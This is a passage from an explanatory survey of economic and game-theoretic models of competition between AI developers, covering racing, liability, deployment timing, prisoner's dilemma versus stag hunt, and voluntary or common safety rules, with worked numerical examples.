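Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. Two assumptions seem to matter most. The first is how a company responds when its supplier does less. Tsoy's client has a target and makes up any shortfall, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to others. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further step costs the specialist more than the last, so without a rule it adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives. The generalist therefore knows that cutting its own work would make the product less safe and reduce revenue. With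 the rule, it no longer has that worry. The second assumption is when the companies bargain. Tsoy's provider bargains after it has invested, so poor safety work lowers its fee, whereas the generalist secures its share before it invests.

Which model is more accurate therefore depends on whether a client can do the work the developer leaves undone. A travel agency can probably teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it is much less likely to be able to remove a dangerous capability from a language model that somebody else trained.

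Laufer and colleagues also find that regulation can raise both companies' profits. If the regulator requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this by promising each other to do more, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. This counts against the strong version of the claim, since even in a market where buyers pay for every improvement in safety, two companies that care only about money can end up with less safety and less profit than they would under a rule binding both.

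### Safety as a condition of entry

In both of these models, extra safety brings in money. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) instead treats safety as a threshold that a company has to meet. A company suffers reputational damage if its AI violates safety expectations too often, but it gains nothing by being safer than the threshold requires, because users choose whichever product performs best.

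An established company competes with a new one. Each splits its training examples, using some to train its AI to give the most useful answer and the rest to train it to give the safest one. The two aims partly conflict, so a company that uses more examples for safety has a less useful product. The established company faces a stricter safety threshold. This threshold comes partly from law, since regulators tend to demand more of AI systems that took more computing power to train, and partly from the market, since a product with many users has more people to discover its failures.

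The new company can therefore win customers with much less data than the established one. If it faces no safety threshold, it needs only a finite amount to beat an established company with unlimited data, because safety work limits the established company's performance. The advantage can be large even when both have limited data. With a growth rate that earlier researchers estimated for language models, there is a range in which the new company needs to increase its data only about eightfold when the established company's data increases sixteenfold. Beyond that range, more data for the established company barely raises the amount the new company needs.

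A looser safety threshold for small companies is good for competition but bad for safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that small companies can exploit it and produce a race to the bottom. If newcomers and incumbents faced the same threshold, newcomers would lose this advantage but find the market harder to enter.

The contrast with Tsoy comes from the alignment tax, the loss of usefulness caused by safety work. Tsoy assumes that clients have already decided how to balance safety against usefulness, and that more data only helps them reach that balance with fewer mistakes. Extra safety training then costs money but never makes the product worse. If safety work makes a product less useful, and users notice the loss more than the benefit, the careless company gains customers. The model of entry covers only whether a newcomer can attract users at first, not whether it would survive a later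 scandal.

### How far the optimistic results reach

Tsoy's model supports the claim for little beyond customer-facing safety. It covers errors that companies can steadily reduce with more data, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that accidents cost the client money. When harm falls on outsiders and costs the client nothing, *b* is zero. With *β* at 0.5, a client that bears 10 per cent of the avoidable harm aims for 22 per cent as much safety data as one that bears all of it, and avoidable accidents are more than twice as common.

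The model is also about competition between clients, whereas the dispute about AI safety is mostly about competition between developers. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which clients cannot switch freely, and finds that competition between providers lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This does not support the idea of a race to the top among developers. The main results also assume that AI lowers costs only modestly, so that no client can use it to drive the others out of business.

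The model also leaves out the sales a provider could lose by taking longer. The provider finishes its safety training before bargaining begins, and no rival can launch in the meantime. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper that focuses instead on the race between developers.

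## Models in which developers race

Models of a race between developers focus on what a developer gains by finishing before its rivals and what it will risk to do so. They include little about what customers will pay for safety.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

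A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. Its payoff when a rival wins safely depends on what the paper calls enmity. With no enmity the payoff is also 1, and with total enmity it is 0, the same as in a disaster. A company that cares only about profit in a winner-take-all market has close to total enmity.

If enmity is total, capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, then two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races will end in disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Safety falls because a team benefits from its safety work only if it wins, and each of five evenly matched teams wins a fifth of the time, rather than half the time as with two. Each team therefore gains less from being careful, while a small cut in safety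 still improves its odds of winning by as many percentage points as it would with two teams.

More knowledge can also raise the danger. If two teams can see each other's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level the team behind would overtake it by taking more risk. A lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves 90 per cent. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when neither team knows any capability, including its own. In this example the average is also 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams cut safety to compensate.

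Secrecy is not always safer, because two teams that discover a wide gap between them can both relax. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies the original result for this reason, and also finds that a race never becomes safer when a small lead counts for more. These results concern information about capability. A developer that publishes its safety methods without revealing how close it is to its next model does not give its rivals the same reason to hurry.

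The danger depends heavily on enmity. If each of two uninformed teams values a rival's safe success at half its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. The same happens even with total enmity if the importance of differences in skill, relative to shortcuts, doubles. In the model, then, races end badly when rivals are numerous, hostile and closely matched and cutting safety is an effective way to get ahead, but not in general.

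### Test first or deploy now

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how a firm decides when to deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. The firm can deploy the system at once, or it can test it in the first of two periods and decide in the second whether to deploy it. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, because an unsafe system causes an accident and the firm then withdraws it. Testing reveals less because it misses some unsafe systems, though it never identifies a safe system as unsafe.

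Consider a firm without rivals. It does not receive the whole benefit of its product, because customers gain something beyond the price they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. It also does not pay for all the harm an accident does. Choi and colleagues show that the firm's interest matches society's when

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose an accident would do $100bn of harm and the firm would pay $10bn of it. External harm is then $90bn, so the ratio on the left is 90/10, or 9. If customers gain $2bn for every $1bn of profit, the ratio on the right is 2. The firm passes on a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, so it is too eager to deploy.

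The two ratios would be equal if a court made the firm pay $33bn, a third of the harm, because the firm keeps a third of the benefit. If the firm had to pay the full $100bn, it would hold back some products whose value to customers justifies the risk.

The table applies the model to this firm, on the assumptions that the firm earns $1bn in each period if the system is safe, testing catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems, and both periods count equally. The percentages are the chance that the system is unsafe.

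| | Deploy at once | Test first | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that pays $10bn of the harm | Below 11% | 11% to 33% | Above 33% |
| Best for society | Below 3.6% | 3.6% to 13% | Above 13% |

If the chance is 10 per cent, the firm deploys immediately, although testing first would be better for society. If the chance is 20 per cent, the firm tests and may then deploy a system that society would be better off without. Raising the firm's liability to $33bn makes the first row identical to the second. A developer with no competitors could therefore behave well without a common rule, as long as courts set its liability at the right level.

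### How a rival changes the decision

Now suppose there are two such firms. Each could earn $1bn in a period if it were alone in the market, and they split the market if both are in it. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an accident would cost a firm $10bn if it were alone in the market. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose testing catches every unsafe system.

A firm that deploys alone without testing can expect to earn $900m (90% of $1bn) and pay $1bn (10% of $10bn), for a net loss of $100m. If the firms could decide together, they would both test first. But a firm that deploys early and turns out to be safe keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. This lead matters only if both systems are safe. Because the firms use similar methods, their risks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, both systems are safe 85.5% of the time.

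| Share the early firm keeps | Expected value of the lead | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $43m | Both test first |
| 60% | $86m | Both test first, or both deploy at once |
| 65% | $128m | Both deploy at once |

At 65 per cent, the lead is worth more than the $100m loss, so each firm deploys immediately, regardless of what it expects the other to do. Because both deploy at the same time, neither gets a lead, and each ends up $50m worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

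At 60 per cent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. If a firm expects its rival to wait, it should wait too, since the lead is worth less than the loss. If it expects its rival to deploy, it should also deploy, because the two would share the market and the expected loss. Deploying would then cost it only $50m, while waiting would give the rival a lead worth $86m. Both firms would prefer that both wait, but a rumour that one is about to launch can make the other launch. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy too early.

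Liability can still help. In this example, neither firm would deploy early, even at a 65 per cent share, if an accident cost a firm alone in the market more than about $11.6bn. But a level of liability that gives two firms the right joint incentive does not generally remove each firm's temptation to get ahead of the other. Courts would need to set liability higher to offset the race, by an amount that depends on the value of the lead. Choi and colleagues also recommend reducing the lead, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would also give academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike and their risks less closely linked. They accept that governments may have limited means of doing either, and say that direct rules such as the EU's AI Act may then be warranted.

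### When competition causes too little deployment

Competition can also discourage deployment. If testing is unreliable and two firms' systems are so similar that deploying one reveals whether the other is safe, each firm would like its rival to go first. One or both then hold back, even though both might profit if both deployed and learned from the results. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

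They find three regimes by setting a firm's liability equal to its profit for one period and raising the chance that a system is unsafe:

- *Race to the bottom.* Firms may deploy too early when the risk is moderate and the lead is large. At a 55 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, the early firm must keep more than 61 per cent of the market. At 60 per cent, it must keep more than 75 per cent.
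- *Insufficient entry.* Firms may deploy too little when the lead is smaller, or when the risk is between two-thirds and about 73 per cent, however large the lead.
- *No distortion.* Above about 73 per cent, neither firm deploys before testing, whether the two compete or cooperate.

The benchmark is the outcome that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Whether each problem occurs also depends on how accurate testing is and how similar the systems are. These regimes rest on the assumption that firms avoid a race driven by fear of missing out whenever both would be better off waiting. The risks are high because liability is so low that deploying an untested system is profitable on average up to a 50 per cent chance of an accident. With higher liability, the same sequence would presumably begin at lower risks.

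A race to the bottom is therefore most likely for products that are dangerous but still tempting to release. An executive who thought a system would almost certainly fail would not release it to beat a rival. Choi and colleagues find that better testing can make a race to the bottom either more or less likely, because it makes waiting more attractive to each firm but also more valuable to both firms jointly.

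### Speed, safety and the number of firms

The firms in that model choose only when to release a product. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms choose how carefully to build it. They are racing to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

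If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Dziuda says the race becomes riskier "as the firms try to outpace one another" (quoted by UChicago Harris, 2026). In this model, having more firms can be bad for everyone, including the firms, whereas competition policy usually treats it as good for the public.

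A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning but still face most of the danger, because doom would affect it whether or not it took part.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, that doom is worth −100, and that whoever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth −12 on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 100), so the firm would not build AGI if the alternative were that nobody did. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same 20 per cent chance of doom without the chance of a prize, an outcome worth −20. Because −12 is better than −20, the firm tries to win even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

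This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives a company a selfish reason to ask for a common rule, which would let it slow down without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that support for industry-wide rules need not be public-spirited. The model also implies that having fewer firms can make people safer. Established companies would welcome fewer competitors for ordinary commercial reasons, so a company's support for regulation does not reveal its motive.

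The critical number also affects whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also reduces the risk of doom, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but when there are more than the critical number, it makes doom more likely. A limit on chips might therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in one with few, so a regulator would need to know whether the number of firms was above the critical number.

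### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Rivals in such a game have no reason to keep a promise to hold back unless something punishes them for breaking it. If the race is a different kind of game, they might hold back once they trust each other.

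Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND research institute, model two countries, though two companies could face similar choices. Each player develops AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster pace with less attention to risk. Whoever finishes first gets a larger prize than the other. If either player goes fast, both pay a cost for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

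(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* is the prize for finishing first, *B* the prize for finishing second, *x* the chance that a careful player beats a fast one, and *c* the cost of the danger to each player. The left side is what a player gains by going fast while its rival is careful. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 25 per cent and *c* is 10, the gain is 20, which is more than the cost of 10. In the table, player A's payoff comes first.

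| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **A goes fast** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by going fast and 60 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 50 by going fast and 30 by being careful. So A goes fast in either case, and B does the same. Each gets 50, but would have gotten 60 if both had been careful.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this description. It responds to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who believes the incentive to race would make any arms-control agreement on superintelligence unstable. In the post's model, each side either builds a superintelligent AI or pauses. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. If one side wins with a safe AI, it gains as much as the other loses. If the winner's AI escapes control, both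 sides are doomed.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, and that the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B builds, A should build too, because −18 is better than −26. But if B pauses, A should pause, because 0 is better than −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will stay. Both pausing and both building are stable once each side is confident of what the other will do.

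The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from doom. This threshold is 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to pause should be possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call the contest between states to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma", because the beliefs that might lead a country to race also imply that racing could destroy it.

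The two sources disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that in RAND's model, too, raising the harm assigned to the danger from 10 to 30 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both players can safely be careful. The LessWrong post accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is low. They still disagree about how large the danger is compared with the prize, which neither model can settle.

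### What assurance about rivals would change

In RAND's first example, proof that B will be careful does not make A careful, because A gets 70 instead of 60 by taking advantage of B's caution. The two sides would need penalties for going fast or a smaller prize for finishing first.

In the stag hunt, assurance that the other developer will pause can be enough to make each one pause. With a 20 per cent chance of doom, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. A needs more confidence as the danger falls towards the crossover. With a 12 per cent chance of doom, it should pause only if it thinks B is at least 81 per cent likely to pause. Outside audits and monitoring of large computing centres would be valuable even without penalties, because each side could check that the other had stopped.

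Differences of opinion about risk make assurance harder, because one optimistic developer is enough to start a race. Suppose that A thinks the chance of doom is 5 per cent, B thinks it is 20 per cent, and each knows the other's view. A is then in a prisoner's dilemma and builds whether or not B does. B knows this, so it builds too, although it would have paused if A had been equally worried.

The argument is also weaker for companies than for people or countries. A company that counts only its owners' money cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1tn and could gain another $1tn by winning, doom is only as bad for it as winning is good, and the crossover rises to 50 per cent. Below that, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Executives who value their own lives and other people's may see the same situation as a stag hunt, but then restraint depends on their concern for something other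 than profit. Even they may not hold back, because, as a reader of the post observed, someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning much more than the post assumes.

Repetition can help players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI arrives at an unknown time and each player earns something from its existing products in the meantime. Both players may remain careful if careful development earns more in those rounds. Assuming the figures in RAND's table and players that each stick to one strategy, careful development has to earn at least 1.1 more per round when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 10 more when the chance is 50 per cent. Customers who pay extra for reliable products could therefore hold back a race while AGI seems distant, but they would need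 to pay much more as it came closer.

Players can also threaten to go fast permanently if a rival goes fast. The threat works only if they can detect that the rival has done so and rounds remain in which to punish it.

### The first-mover advantage is an assumption

These models assume how much a company gains by being first rather than measuring it. *Racing to the Precipice* makes the race winner-takes-all, Choi and colleagues give the early firm more than half the market, and RAND's model sets a larger prize for first place than for second. A small change in the assumption can change the result. In the example with two firms, both test before deploying if an early firm would keep 55 per cent of the market, but both deploy immediately if it would keep 65 per cent.

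Besides the cost of switching suppliers, Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect an advantage from leading. An early product attracts users, whose questions and corrections help improve it. A company with a better model can use it to write the software for the next one. And as the cost of building a leading model rises, a market of a given size supports fewer companies. But Choi and colleagues also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an advantage when competitors can obtain similar data or when additional data soon stops improving a model much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their players might choose differently if following were better than leading.

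In RAND's model, going fast improves a player's chance of finishing first, but Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that slows the player down. A company that expected this would have a selfish reason to be careful even in a close race.

Choi and colleagues also depart from the real industry by treating the firms as identical and leaving out spending on safety research. They acknowledge that companies differ, and mention Anthropic's strong commitment to safety. But they also quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter is one person's account, and Sharma does not say in it how much of that pressure came from competitors.

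They also assume in their main results that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more damage. This is plausible for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a model that criminals have already copied. When a firm can't undo a deployment, it no longer benefits from discovering the danger early, so waiting becomes more attractive. But a lead over a rival is still worth as much if the system turns out to be safe, so the firm may deploy anyway.

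## Models of restraint by one developer and by all

A developer that refuses to join a race cannot stop its rivals from racing, so how much safer it makes the world depends on how they respond. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates this effect for an imaginary industry of three developers and compares it with the effect of a common rule that slows all of them.

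### How danger builds up in Gan's model

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. It chooses the share for capability research once, for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and serving customers gets the rest.

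Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays a developer by only four months, from 18 months to 22. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer has more compute when it reaches the later stages. Research also has diminishing returns, and four times the compute only doubles the pace.

The danger is that a developer loses control of its AI. Gan writes the hazard, the monthly rate at which this happens, as

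hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, *v* is how fast capability grows, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 per cent. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also leaves people exposed to each model for longer. With Gan's numbers, the gain in safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so going slower is safer.

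### Two reasons to hurry

One reason is that developers compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start improves a developer's chance of winning it. A year's lead over two level rivals raises that chance from a third to 55 per cent.

The other is an externality. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three, but each developer counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. A developer will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces total hazard by at least

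*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), *κ* the strength of the contest (0.075 per month) and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value (50 per cent). The first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so each developer needs a reduction of about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule designed to maximise the developers' joint profit would need only 0.25 per cent. It would count the losses of all three, and it would ignore the contest because one of them wins the prize at any speed.

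| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The rule in the third row would nearly stop capability research for more than five years. The calculation leaves out customers and victims outside the industry, so developers would choose this rule for their own sake if they could hold one another to it. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would still leave the chance of catastrophe at almost one in two.

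Requiring developers to spend on safety helps less than limiting their speed. If every racing developer must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, each raises its research share to the maximum of 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers.

| Compute spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe if developers race | Under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

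Both measures together would cut the risk from 75.0 to 4.1 per cent, but the limit on research does most of the work.

### What one developer achieves alone

Suppose one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, as the common rule would require, and the other two remain free to choose. They cut their own shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint gives a similar proportion. If the developer cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do the same.

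Most of the reduction in risk comes from the cautious developer's own restraint. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall to 61 per cent even if the rivals ignored that restraint, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

An 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe is still very large, but the developer that provides it loses money because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. The table uses Gan's formulas to show each developer's expected value, including the chance that a catastrophe destroys it, scaled so that the value is 100 when all three race.

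| | One developer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 |
| It slows down and the others respond | 80 | 210 |
| All three slow down | 330 | 330 |
| It races at 50% while the others stay slow | 470 | 110 |

In Gan's model of three developers, one that slows down alone loses a fifth of its value, while its rivals' value doubles. All three would be much better off if they slowed down together, but each could then gain another 40 per cent by going back to racing. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold.

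Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, and Gan uses the 53.6 per cent in the earlier table as a guide to how large this effect could be. But that figure assumes a common rule that binds every developer to a 25 per cent safety share. The accord has no such rule, so it would probably achieve less.

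The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions. The developers in his model already know how dangerous their systems are, so they cannot learn anything from an audit that would make them slow down. But a real board might change its plans after an auditor's warning.

### Why open source would slow the race

Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on research. They would all work from the same findings, so none could get ahead, and speed would not help anyone win the prize.

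Publication would also remove the externality. A developer that does more research on its own gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the harm it adds. If developers shared everything, the same research would bring everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so the developer's own benefit would also shrink to a third. The ratio of benefit to harm would then be the same for the developer as for the industry.

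Gan calls this an ideal case. A developer that publishes late has a head start until then, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals use whatever the developers publish. It also treats the danger as loss of control, so it does not count misuse by criminals who read the findings. A developer that expects its rivals to publish would do better by keeping its own work secret, so making all of them publish would take another common rule.

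### How much the assumptions build in

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which tentatively proposes American regulations. Both figures are judgements about a scenario, not measurements.

Gan also sets the strength of the contest to match an assumed outcome. He assumes that racing developers spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research, calculates that they must then be giving up a hazard reduction of 8.3 per cent a month, and attributes to the contest whatever the other forces cannot explain. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75 per cent, so he attributes 7.5 per cent to the contest. By this measure the contest accounts for 94 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but he acknowledges that this share is partly a result of how he set the contest's strength.

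The contest's share of the added chance of catastrophe depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the externality. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap in that chance between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent, because the externality triples the weight each developer gives to every private gain from speed, including the prize. The average is 65 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the externality matters more than the contest.

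For some values, no contest of any strength would make developers choose a 50 per cent research share:

- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger then falls in fewer months, so a developer that hurries avoids more exposure to each model.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Developers would then spend more than 50 per cent on research even if speed won no prize.
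- The risk that remains after a 12-month pause for safety research is above about 49 per cent. Gan assumes 40 per cent.
- More than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having models in use rather than from training stronger ones. Gan assumes half.

Developers still race in these cases. When Gan shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months and keeps the contest at its original strength, they spend the maximum of 95 per cent on research.

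The limit of 11.8 per cent matters most for the dispute about incentives. Gan's developers know that racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and race anyway, so only a powerful contest can explain their behaviour. Executives who put the risk at 10 per cent would race without one. Taking away the prize for speed might then do little, whereas convincing them that the risk was higher might do a lot. (Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.)

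The case for delay also depends on steady progress in safety research. If developers learned nothing from it, waiting would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

### When two firms can pace themselves

Unlike the developers in Gan's model, the two profit-maximising firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed when a rival does. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see how far the other has got. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only if at least one firm goes above the threshold.

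In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader waits for it, as long as safety is not too far behind, and the two then advance together no faster than the threshold. Whether this is stable depends on the risk of disaster above the threshold. If that risk is constant, the two critical levels are

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and *β* is how fast its profit shrinks when its rival develops at full speed. Suppose *g* is one half, *α* is 20 per cent a year and *β* is 10 per cent.

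| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace |
| 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| Above 10% | Pacing is stable and constant racing is not |

Below 5 per cent, the firms gain more from the extra profit growth of racing than they lose from the danger. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both would prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival always races gains little by slowing down, because it gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. If each firm threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, they can sustain pacing whenever both do better by pacing than by racing.

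Profit-seeking firms can therefore slow down without a common rule, but only when the danger is large compared with their profits. The firms in this example would accept a 4 per cent yearly risk, which adds up to about one in three over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their own future profits, and say that pacing would be easier if firms also counted other people's losses. If *α* and *β* were twice as large, the firms would race at any risk below 10 per cent a year, so when AI profits grow faster, AI has to be more dangerous before self-interest makes firms slow down.

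Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to race.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers often use an AI system internally for some time before they release it. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that abandons restraint can then race unnoticed, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it can keep.

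At the same 15 per cent discount rate and 6 per cent yearly risk, the firms can sustain pacing if each learns of the other's progress within about two years. At a risk of 5.2 per cent, they have to learn within about five months. If the risk is above 10 per cent, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, and if it is below 5 per cent, they cannot sustain it even with immediate disclosure.

Firms can therefore gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an "embedded evaluator", such as the AI testing organisation METR, track a developer's internal progress. This could work without any law, provided both firms already prefer pacing to racing.

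Both versions assume that there are only two firms and that they agree on where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. A more optimistic firm could restart the race, as in the stag hunt.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues put the same considerations in a more general form, as five conditions that favour cooperation:

- *High trust.* Each developer thinks the others will probably be careful.
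- *Shared upside.* All of them gain a lot if all are careful.
- *Low exposure.* A careful developer loses little if the others are not.
- *Low advantage.* A developer gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- *Shared downside.* All of them do badly if nobody is careful.

In the table based on Gan's model, the shared upside is large, but the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone cannot produce cooperation. A developer that races while the others stay slow gets 470. Suppose fines or lost customers reduced that to 300. Slowing down would then be the better choice for a developer that thought its rivals at least 40 per cent likely to do the same. Markets and liability law can therefore help even when they are too weak to make caution the better choice in every case, because they reduce the trust developers need.

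A developer that shows it is keeping its word can also build trust, which gives the others a reason to keep theirs. A suspected breach weakens that trust. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but Askell and colleagues warn that real agreements can be unclear, and a company may break one without meaning to or without anyone being sure that it has.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Letting developers make a binding promise, and punishing those who break it, can reduce the advantage of cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this in a simulated population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and saves it the cost of precautions, but it may also cause a disaster that wipes out the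 developer's gains.

At that speed, there are three zones, depending on the chance of disaster. Below 33 per cent, taking the risk is best for the developers both individually and jointly. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would be better off if all were safe, but they cut corners anyway. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without any pressure. A regulator that punished all risk-taking would help in the middle zone but do harm in the lowest one, and early in a technology's life the regulator might not know which zone applied.

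In Han and colleagues' model, each developer decides whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it. Only a developer that breaks it faces punishment, which slows it down and can come from the other developer or an outside institution. When risk is low, developers that openly refuse to promise do best, so useful risk-taking continues. In much of the middle zone, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it and punish those that break it.

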